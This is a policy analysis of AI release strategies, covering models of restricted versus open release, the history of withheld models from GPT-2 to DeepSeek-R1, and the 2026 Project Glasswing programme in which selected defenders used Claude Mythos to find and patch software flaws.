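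*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find adaptation measures. It traces harm through five steps: a capability is developed, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Restricted release acts on the spread, and adaptation acts on the three steps after it. For example, international agreements on prosecution and better detection of intruders might deter an attack on a power grid. Stronger defences might make the attack fail, and spare equipment and repair plans would limit the damage if it succeeded.

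Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that resilience has received less attention because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can pressure a few AI companies without any of these. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their recommendation. They show that a delay achieves little without preparation, and a government that has struggled for years to secure hospital networks is unlikely to do so in the few months they think a restriction can provide.

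### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

An adaptation buffer is an average over a whole society, and some people wait longer than others. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine who gains when researchers publish AI work that others could misuse. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2. Critics of that delay had argued by analogy with software flaws, which researchers usually make public after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

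How much attackers gain from publication depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight mainly helps people who are already nearly experts, while trained model weights help people who couldn't have paid to train the model themselves.

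The outcome for defenders also depends on whether an effective remedy exists and how hard it is to spread. Software flaws are usually easy to remedy, since programmers can often write a repair within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to remedy. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. Remedies are even harder to find in nuclear engineering, because the blueprint of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

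Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often resembled vulnerabilities that are hard to patch, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

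That conclusion applies less clearly to models that find software flaws, because defenders can repair what such a model finds. But once the model is published, a software maker still has to run it to find flaws, confirm them and write the repairs, while attackers search with the same model.

Shevlane and Dafoe also set aside the excuse that someone else will publish soon. They think a researcher should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. This makes sense among researchers who share norms, but a developer can't hold foreign competitors to such a rule if they will publish their weights regardless. It should take those releases as given when it plans.

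### Who waits longest under a restriction

Daniel Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around two of these factors, how soon attackers would get the capability anyway and how soon defenders can put it to use. Commey assumes that a laboratory already has an AI system useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep the system under hosted or vetted access, or let chosen defenders use it first and publish the weights later. It can also publish the weights at once, either with safeguards a skilled user could remove or with hardly any.

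Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can get around a restricted release by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through an intermediary or adopting a foreign equivalent. Ordinary defenders, such as independent maintainers of free software, often lack these options. Casual attackers have hardly any of them and depend on a capable model being easy to get.

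While the restriction lasts, each group waits a random time for a substitute. Sophisticated adversaries find one at rate λ_S, and ordinary defenders at rate λ_D. Commey assumes that each rate is constant, so a group that has searched for a year without success is as likely to succeed next month as one that has just begun. The average wait is then 1 divided by the rate. Commey's starting values are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The rates for separate routes to a substitute add together, so blocking theft lowers λ_S but leaves the other routes open.

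To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have the capability, with later years counting for less according to a discount rate, ρ. A group that finds a substitute at time T has it from then on, and that period is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaged over all possible waits, e^(−ρT) equals λ/(λ + ρ). The group's expected discounted time with the capability, A, is therefore

A = (1/ρ) × λ/(λ + ρ)

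Since ρ is the same for everyone, A is larger for whichever group has the larger λ. A restriction therefore gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D. If the laboratory published the weights at once and both groups could use them immediately, neither would have more time than the other. With the starting values and ρ = 0.35, the adversaries' advantage averages about 0.18 discounted years, or roughly two months, though at these rates the defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

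Defenders may be slow for reasons outside their control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a country whose adversaries attack with frontier models while its defenders cannot get anything equivalent because of price, infrastructure or another state's export decision.

The size of the advantage depends on whether the two groups can get access by the same route. If a rival developer publishes equivalent weights after six months on average, and both groups can use them immediately, both rates rise by 2 a year and the adversaries' advantage falls from about two months to about nine days. If open weights are the main substitute, the difference between attackers and defenders comes mostly from who has the skill and hardware to run them.

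Casual attackers are in a very different position. Commey measures what immediate release would add for each group by a chosen date, which is the chance that the group would otherwise still be without a substitute, e^(−λt), multiplied by how useful the capability is to it. The first factor looks like this after one year:

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of having no substitute after one year |
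|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Casual attackers | about 0 | very long | nearly 100% |

A restriction delays casual attackers most because they have few substitutes. That delay is the main benefit of the restriction, even if a foreign intelligence service would get the capability anyway. The size of that benefit depends on how many casual attackers there are and how much harm they would do.

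If a hostile state already has a substitute, the restriction can be justified only by the other harm it prevents. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes argues that policies focused solely on restricting open weights may reduce visibility without proportionally reducing risk. Developers can't monitor a substitute that people run on their own machines.

Even if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D), release is not necessarily better. In Commey's example, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at a rate of 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, immediate release would have added 0.68 units of capability for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders.

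In a simplified version of the model, λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) is also the share of sophisticated adversaries' possible harm that the restriction fails to prevent. At the starting values this share is 73%, so the restriction prevents 27% of the harm. Release is better when the share exceeds a threshold, θ. This threshold is how much worse release would be overall if the restriction stopped these adversaries completely, divided by the harm they could do with immediate access. If θ is 0.6, release is better once λ_S exceeds 0.525 a year, which means an average wait of just under two years for a substitute. If casual misuse is harmful enough to push θ above 1, release is never better, however fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

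### When a head start is long enough to use

A developer can try to help defenders without helping attackers by giving chosen defenders the model first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did this by letting selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview before its general release. But early access protects nobody until the defenders have found the flaws and put repairs in place. Commey asks how likely they are to finish before adversaries find a substitute for the model and before its public release.

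Let μ be the rate at which the chosen defenders deploy protection, and τ the length of the window in years. The probability that they finish in time is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that the race ends before the window closes, whichever side wins.

In a one-year window with μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95, defenders need about five months on average and adversaries slightly more than a year. The first part is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the second is 0.97, so the probability of success is about 0.70. If μ = 0.5 and λ_S = 4 in the same one-year window, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. The first part falls to 0.5/4.5, or 0.11, and the second is 0.99, so the probability of success falls to about 0.11.

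In the first case, a second year raises the probability of success from 0.70 to 0.72, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 0.84. In the second case, even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine. A developer that wants its head start to do more good should therefore usually spend money on helping partners test and install repairs before considering a longer delay.

The formula describes one typical deployment and doesn't account for how many people that deployment protects. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends promoting access widely among defenders while a model's capabilities are modest, and concentrating on mature and critical defenders as those capabilities grow. Mature organisations probably deploy quickly, which raises μ. But choosing them excludes places like the small-town waterworks, which may still be exposed when the window closes unless the chosen partners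 also repair the software it uses.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) judge head starts more favourably in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their model, a defender and an attacker work on the same software flaws, each taking one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a repair, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or work backwards from the repair once it is released.

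Because the defender's path is longer, giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defender much. When both moved from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and the defender's losses hardly changed. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed one generation behind, losses fell by 28%. Landolt and colleagues tested four successive model releases, varying the capability estimates 150 times for each release. Giving the defender the model first was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the trials.

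Those estimates came from an AI model playing five security experts, which is weak evidence about real attacks. A larger limitation is the assumption that the attacker can't get the new capability until the laboratory releases it, which sets Commey's λ_S to zero. Landolt and colleagues recommend a window of 24 weeks when there are two flaws to repair. If λ_S were 0.95 per year, an adversary would have about a 35% chance of finding a substitute within that time, and if it were 4 per year, about 84%. Their result is a good reason to prefer a head start to simultaneous release when no substitute is near, but a much weaker one when an equivalent model is about to appear.

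### Which release policy comes out best

Commey compares the four policies by the welfare each produces, defined as the benefits to users and defenders minus irreversible losses and the harm from misuse and delay. Commey calculates this first with a set of starting values, then with 2,048 combinations that vary 13 of the inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at the starting values | Share of combinations in which it was best |
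|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Hosted or vetted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

At the starting values, letting defenders go first narrowly comes out ahead, with a window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this window as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allows. Of the 642 combinations in which this policy came first, 118 were near ties.

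Commey chose illustrative inputs to show how the mechanisms interact and did not estimate them from data, so the shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. The shares also depend heavily on how wide a range the analyst chooses for each input, so they can change without any new evidence. Restricted access was best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges. With wider ranges it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

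The comparison is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Restricted access was best in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. How quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes had a smaller effect. Restricted access was best in 25.3% of combinations when they were slowest and in 12.9% when they were fastest. In this comparison, the number of amateurs that a release would equip matters more than what China or a major criminal group will soon have, though public arguments about restricting an AI model often concern those adversaries.

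Safeguards that experts can remove are valuable for the same reason. Commey's starting assumptions are that they deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce legitimate defenders' effectiveness by 13%. Open weights with safeguards also did better when many independent defenders added more protection beyond what a few selected ones could provide. They came out ahead in 26.8% of combinations when this added protection was at the low end of its range, and in 60.4% when it was at the high end.

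Commey varies the size of general benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, but always gives more open policies larger ones, which favours openness. Restricted access came out best in 31.5% of combinations when these benefits were smallest and in 6.5% when they were largest.

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route
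- how long different kinds of defenders take to get one that they may legally use, and at what cost
- how long defenders take to turn access into tested protection that is in place
- how many attackers only an easy public release would equip, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra protection wider participation produces, and how the cost of attacking compares with the cost of protecting
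- how often a host's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay on the defender's own systems

Measured lags between models don't provide the first of these, because the date a comparable model appears is not the date a particular gang has it working. The third should be easier to find. A developer that gives partners early access could record when each partner received the model and when that partner's repairs reached users. Commey points out that without such records, nobody can tell a real head start from privileged access that never led to protection.

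## Restricted releases from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1, 2019–2025

Commey had to assume how quickly people find a substitute for a restricted model. Past restrictions give rough evidence of that speed. Developers held back several well-known models between 2019 and early 2025, and the public record shows how outsiders got an equivalent of each one and roughly when.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could sometimes write a coherent page of text. The company published a much smaller version and withheld the larger ones, along with the training code and data. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), said the company did this because people might use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation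 and spam.

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2's results. It hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss how to publish such work. In May 2019, it adopted a staged release.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Announced the full model |
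| May | 355 million | Published sample text from all four sizes and shared the larger ones with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a model contract for sharing unreleased systems |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the last stage of GPT-2's release on the day it happened. Commey counts 264 days between the model's announcement and that last stage.

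By then other people had trained models of the same size. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on a copy, most of it in April and May. Google supplied the computing time, which was the expensive part, through a free programme for researchers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he promised to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He decided not to publish them after discussions with other researchers.

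His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47, according to Leahy's *Addendum* (lower perplexity means better prediction). He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but small differences in the training set-up had weakened his model. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released, though he worried that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better one.

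Two master's students at Brown University did better that August, publishing the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no experience with language models and adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model that other researchers had built to study machine-written news. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google's programme again provided it. OpenAI withheld its own model for almost nine months, but anyone could download a close equivalent after about six.

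Other developers' restraint helped OpenAI's limits on access to GPT-2 last as long as they did. When OpenAI released the third version of the model in August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. The GROVER team and the AI company Hugging Face had also held back their larger models. By November, language models larger than GPT-2 were public, and OpenAI said it had kept to its plan mainly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

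### What OpenAI learned about misuse

OpenAI spent part of the delay looking for misuse of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Staff found some people discussing misuse, probably because of the press coverage in February, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. These people showed little technical understanding, and staff saw no sign of anyone writing code to use GPT-2 for spam. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

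The search relied on monitoring public forums, which reveals little about states or organised criminals, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The result could mean that the delay kept a useful tool from spammers, or that the tool was not much use to them.

The second explanation fits the evidence better. The 774-million-parameter version had been public since August without visible harm. In a Cornell University survey, people found its text almost as credible as the largest model's, rating them 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The next smaller model's text scored 6.07. Solaiman and colleagues also thought it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from models like these without a person checking them.

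Partners with early access to GPT-2 learned something about possible defences. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained versions of the model to write propaganda for four extremist positions, which showed that a determined group could do the same. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company thought everyday use would probably require at least 99.9% accuracy.

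Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, argued in MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's results give this some support, because detectors worked better when trained on text from larger models. But OpenAI had published samples of that text in May, so outsiders could do part of this research without the weights.

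Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release would mainly affect attackers with low or moderate skill. Commey's model later gave a similar result for casual attackers. Giving defenders a head start by contract was also slow for OpenAI, which recruited four research partners and had to negotiate extensively with each. More partners would have meant more research, but also a higher risk of the model leaking.

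### GPT-3 and the price of catching up

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Partly for commercial reasons and partly because of concerns about misuse, OpenAI sold hosted access to the model and never published the weights. At first it sold access only to applicants it approved, but it dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

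In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, Shevlane observes that OpenAI had power over GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, for a limited time, nobody else had them. That time was longer for GPT-3 because of its size, since few groups could pay to train anything comparable. One interviewee said that leverage in the field comes from having access to a big computer.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a late-2022 Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier, estimates how long this protection lasted. It covers nine models, seven of which Cottier counts as similar to GPT-3 in design and purpose and at least as capable. Some groups took longer than others to catch up.

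By December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 was published, its strongest competitor had a better model. DeepMind, then Google's sister company, had built Gopher, but it did not announce the model until December 2021 and did not release the weights.

It took outside researchers 23 months to get the weights of a model as good as GPT-3. In May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, the first publicly known successful attempt to copy GPT-3. Its accuracy on 14 tests was about 2% lower on average, which Cottier counted as equal. The weights were not fully open, because researchers had to apply to Meta for them, but Cottier thought that hundreds or thousands of researchers could get them. As of 15 November 2022, nearly two and a half years after GPT-3 appeared, he was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model that was clearly better.

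Meta's copy cost much less than the original. Cottier was 90% confident that the true cost fell within each range in the table.

| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

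Better chips explain part of the fall. Meta trained its model on Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Training very large models had also become easier because other developers had published methods and free software for it. The estimates for GPT-3 are uncertain. Shevlane cites about $5 million for its computing, at the bottom of Cottier's range for the final run, but even the bottom of that range is more than twice the top of the range for OPT-175B.

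### What slowed the followers and what helped them

Cottier ranks computing power as the main obstacle and expertise as the second. He estimates that computing for an average project of this kind cost 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text for training.

Money and skill could partly replace each other. Only the best three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to match GPT-3 with about $2 million for computing. A team with $10 million could make more mistakes and still succeed, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have been enough, though few teams that small had that much money. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had publicly produced such a model without a larger company's help.

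Google and DeepMind had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3 first, so these obstacles don't explain why they didn't. In Cottier's view, they hadn't appreciated how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they get larger. They learned this from GPT-3 and went on to build their own models.

Cottier considers publicity about GPT-3's capabilities the most important factor in speeding up the developers who followed OpenAI, ahead of donated computing and free training software. Much of the excitement began when early users of the hosted service posted examples of its output online. OpenAI could keep the weights secret, but its competitors learned from every impressive demonstration that a large language model was worth the money.

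A developer can also delay publishing its research. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months and that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine, counting from when each could have been ready. Both companies seem to have done so partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thinks the delays probably slowed other developers significantly but doesn't estimate by how much. He guesses that if nobody had published the relevant research, another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later, though he considers anything from one to 18 months plausible.

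Technical details mattered more to smaller groups. OpenAI's paper listed its training settings, and Cottier estimates that such a list saves a follower about 8% of its computing costs. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, probably saved a month on a smaller model by copying those settings, but lost about two months because nobody had published suitable training code. Small groups can gain or lose months depending on how much developers share of their settings and code, even when the best model's weights stay secret.

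Once a group had the weights, it could use them cheaply. Cottier calculates that a group could produce 150 million words in a day with BLOOM, an openly available model of similar size, by renting $240 of computing power. The same quantity from OpenAI's hosted service would have cost $4,000. Matching 1% of the volume of text posted on Twitter for a year would have cost about $160,000 for computing and $250,000 for staff. A propaganda agency could afford that far more easily than it could train a model, so restricting the weights had more effect than the price of running them.

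Cottier warns that many of these figures could be wrong by a large factor, and that his conclusions come from a few cases in one field. He also left out leaks and theft because neither seemed to have affected the spread of large language models, though that changed within months.

### DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

Image generators had already shown other ways a restriction could fail. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The company put the public on a waiting list while it studied the risks, including violent images and fake photographs of real people.

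Meanwhile, Stability AI and its partners developed Stable Diffusion, which did much the same thing as OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Solaiman recounts its early leak. By late August 2022, less than five months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, anyone with a good gaming computer could run Stable Diffusion. Users could now make at home many of the pictures that OpenAI refused to make.

OpenAI dropped its waiting list at the end of September. The timing suggests that competition sped up the decision. But OpenAI had been admitting large numbers of people since July and said that its safeguards had improved, so it might have opened the service that autumn anyway.

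In February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied, for non-commercial use only, and said it was limiting access to prevent misuse. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread widely.

Meta had reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most standard tests. The leak gave the public a model comparable to GPT-3 33 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, without users having to pay for its training. OpenAI had reduced the risk of such a leak with GPT-2 by sharing the largest version with only a few partners, but this also led to much less outside research.

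### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Paying customers could use it immediately. OpenAI withheld the weights and most details of the training method, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It said it wanted to be able to monitor the unedited reasoning, and also cited competitive advantage. The full reasoning would have been especially valuable to anyone trying to distil the model.

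The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview. DeepSeek reported results close to those of the finished o1 in mathematics and programming, and described its method in a paper. It had taken a strong general model and rewarded it for correct answers, which a program could check, so the model learned by trial and error which ways of reasoning were useful.

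DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence, along with six smaller distilled models. Commey argues that the release made it easier for several kinds of user to get an adequate substitute and shortened the advantage any one American developer could gain by withholding a model. The smaller models mattered for users without a data centre because the full R1 needed a server with several expensive chips.

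OpenAI soon said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Distillation might have improved the general model DeepSeek started from, but it can't fully explain R1, because OpenAI had hidden the reasoning that a copier would have needed most. As with GPT-3, competitors learned something valuable from the release itself, in this case that longer reasoning was worth pursuing. DeepSeek already had the chips, the staff and the general model, so it could act on that information within months.

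### How the restrictions ended

The table below counts the time until outsiders could get an equivalent model, even if the developer's own restriction continued.

| Model | What the developer held back | Time to an equivalent | What ended the restriction's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Weights of the largest version | About 6 months | Replication by students, then planned release |
| GPT-3 | Weights | 23 months, for approved researchers | Replication by Meta |
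| DALL·E 2 | Weights, and at first general access | Under 5 months | An independent rival |
| Stable Diffusion | Weights, for a short time | 12 days | A leak |
| LLaMA | Weights, except for approved researchers | About a week | A leak |
| o1 | Weights, full reasoning and training method | About 4 months | An independent rival |

Leaks ended restrictions fastest because they let others use a model without paying to train one. In both leaks, the developer had already given the weights to many people or was preparing to publish them. Nobody is publicly known to have obtained the weights of GPT-3, DALL·E 2 or o1, which OpenAI kept on its own servers.

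Replication took longer, and its speed depended heavily on cost. The students who copied GPT-2 needed about $50,000 of computing, while Meta needed about $6 million to copy GPT-3. A developer can estimate that cost when it decides what to withhold, but it has more trouble predicting independent rivals, which may already be working in secret. According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI didn't know before announcing GPT-2 whether or when other laboratories would develop similar systems, and later it could rarely find out how far attempts to copy the model had got.

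GPT-2 is the only one of the six whose restriction ended on its developer's schedule. OpenAI could study each version before releasing the next, and it could have stopped if it had found serious misuse. After the Brown students published their copy in August, OpenAI could still have withheld its own weights, but that would no longer have kept the capability from the public.

These six cases can't show how long a typical restriction lasts. They are famous partly because the restrictions failed in public. If a company keeps a model secret and nobody matches it, there is no leak or rival release to record. Even Gopher, which DeepMind eventually described in a paper, was unknown to the public for its first year. Commey similarly says that five releases between 2019 and 2026 illustrate differences in timing but can't show how common each pattern is.

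The dates also don't show how much harm the delays prevented. To measure that, researchers would need to compare what attackers did with a restricted model and what they did with a similar model released immediately.

The table also doesn't show a steady trend towards shorter restrictions. GPT-3's weights went unmatched almost four times as long as GPT-2's, mainly because GPT-3 cost so much more to train. The four months for o1 are harder to compare with either, because o1 was on sale throughout and its customers already had the capability that DeepSeek was trying to match.

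## Restricted releases in 2026: Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

OpenAI shared GPT-2 early with four research partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a far more dangerous model to about fifty organisations so that they could fix software before attackers had comparable tools. The US government then ordered restrictions on Anthropic's next models and later asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

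| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing partners only |
| 2 June | Anthropic admits about 150 more organisations; President Trump signs an executive order on frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic takes them offline for everyone |
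| 26 June | Some US organisations get Mythos 5 back; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### Mythos Preview and its first users

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that programs well enough to find unreported flaws in software and to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a computer. Its ability to write exploits was largely new. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's comparison of two models on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

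Willison pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified here. He checked one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw that let anyone crash a server running the OpenBSD operating system. He found that OpenBSD had issued a fix on 25 March and that the surrounding code was about 27 years old, as Anthropic had claimed.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust results it wouldn't publish in detail. The objection is fair, although Anthropic can't describe an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers. But his claim about Mythos's ability is hard to reconcile with outside tests that Anthropic cites in its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute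 found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it could block their most dangerous output.

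On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

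These are sensible criteria for a small programme, because a repair to a widely used product protects everyone who installs it. But a private company still decided who most needed protection. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that a place in such a programme was becoming a competitive advantage for security firms.

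### How much the head start repaired

After one month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Some partners were also releasing patches faster. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

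Anthropic separately used its models to search open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Progress there is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes running totals on a public dashboard. A post on the Openwall (2026) software security mailing list preserved the totals for 22 May, and the dashboard gives those for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
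|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The total reported rose by nearly 3,500, while the total patched rose by 532.

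These totals are imprecise. The November figures cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview, and some flaws that Anthropic reported directly may turn out not to be real. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, so the patch count is probably too low. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell between October and November because the company found that many reported flaws were duplicates and stopped counting them.

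Most of the delay comes from human work. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce the flaws its models find, judge how serious they are and write reports. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94% of them, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the reviewed findings on to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known or not worth repairing, and others were waiting for someone to report them. Anthropic therefore holds details of many real, unrepaired flaws, which would be very useful to a thief.

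The maintainers were also overloaded. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl, said in spring that he was spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports, many of them very good. By May several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but at that point maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. The average leaves out the other 455, so it understates how long patching takes.

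Outside checks suggest that Claude overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. In about early September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's detailed ledger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). This roughly matches Anthropic's figures from May, when reviewers confirmed 62% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious.

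Garrity also found that the ledger listed 202 repaired flaws when the dashboard showed 421, and that maintainers had repaired at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. The second finding reflects a drawback of the long queue, which is that someone else, possibly an attacker, may discover a flaw while it waits for review.

Commercial software did much better. Anthropic also sells a tool called Claude Security, which finds flaws in a customer's code and suggests repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The flaws in the companies' code may also have been easier to fix.

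This matters for judging head starts because Commey's formula uses a single deployment rate, μ, for the chosen defenders, while Glasswing suggests at least two very different rates. Mozilla could repair hundreds of flaws for one version of its browser, while volunteer projects had repaired about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic reported in seven months. Early access to the best model did little for the volunteers because they lacked time to check reports and write patches.

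A patch also protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't count them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* mentions a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw. Landolt and colleagues assumed that everyone would need about nine weeks to install a patch. Someone with a model like Mythos could spend most of that time attacking people who had not yet installed it.

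### Two names for one model

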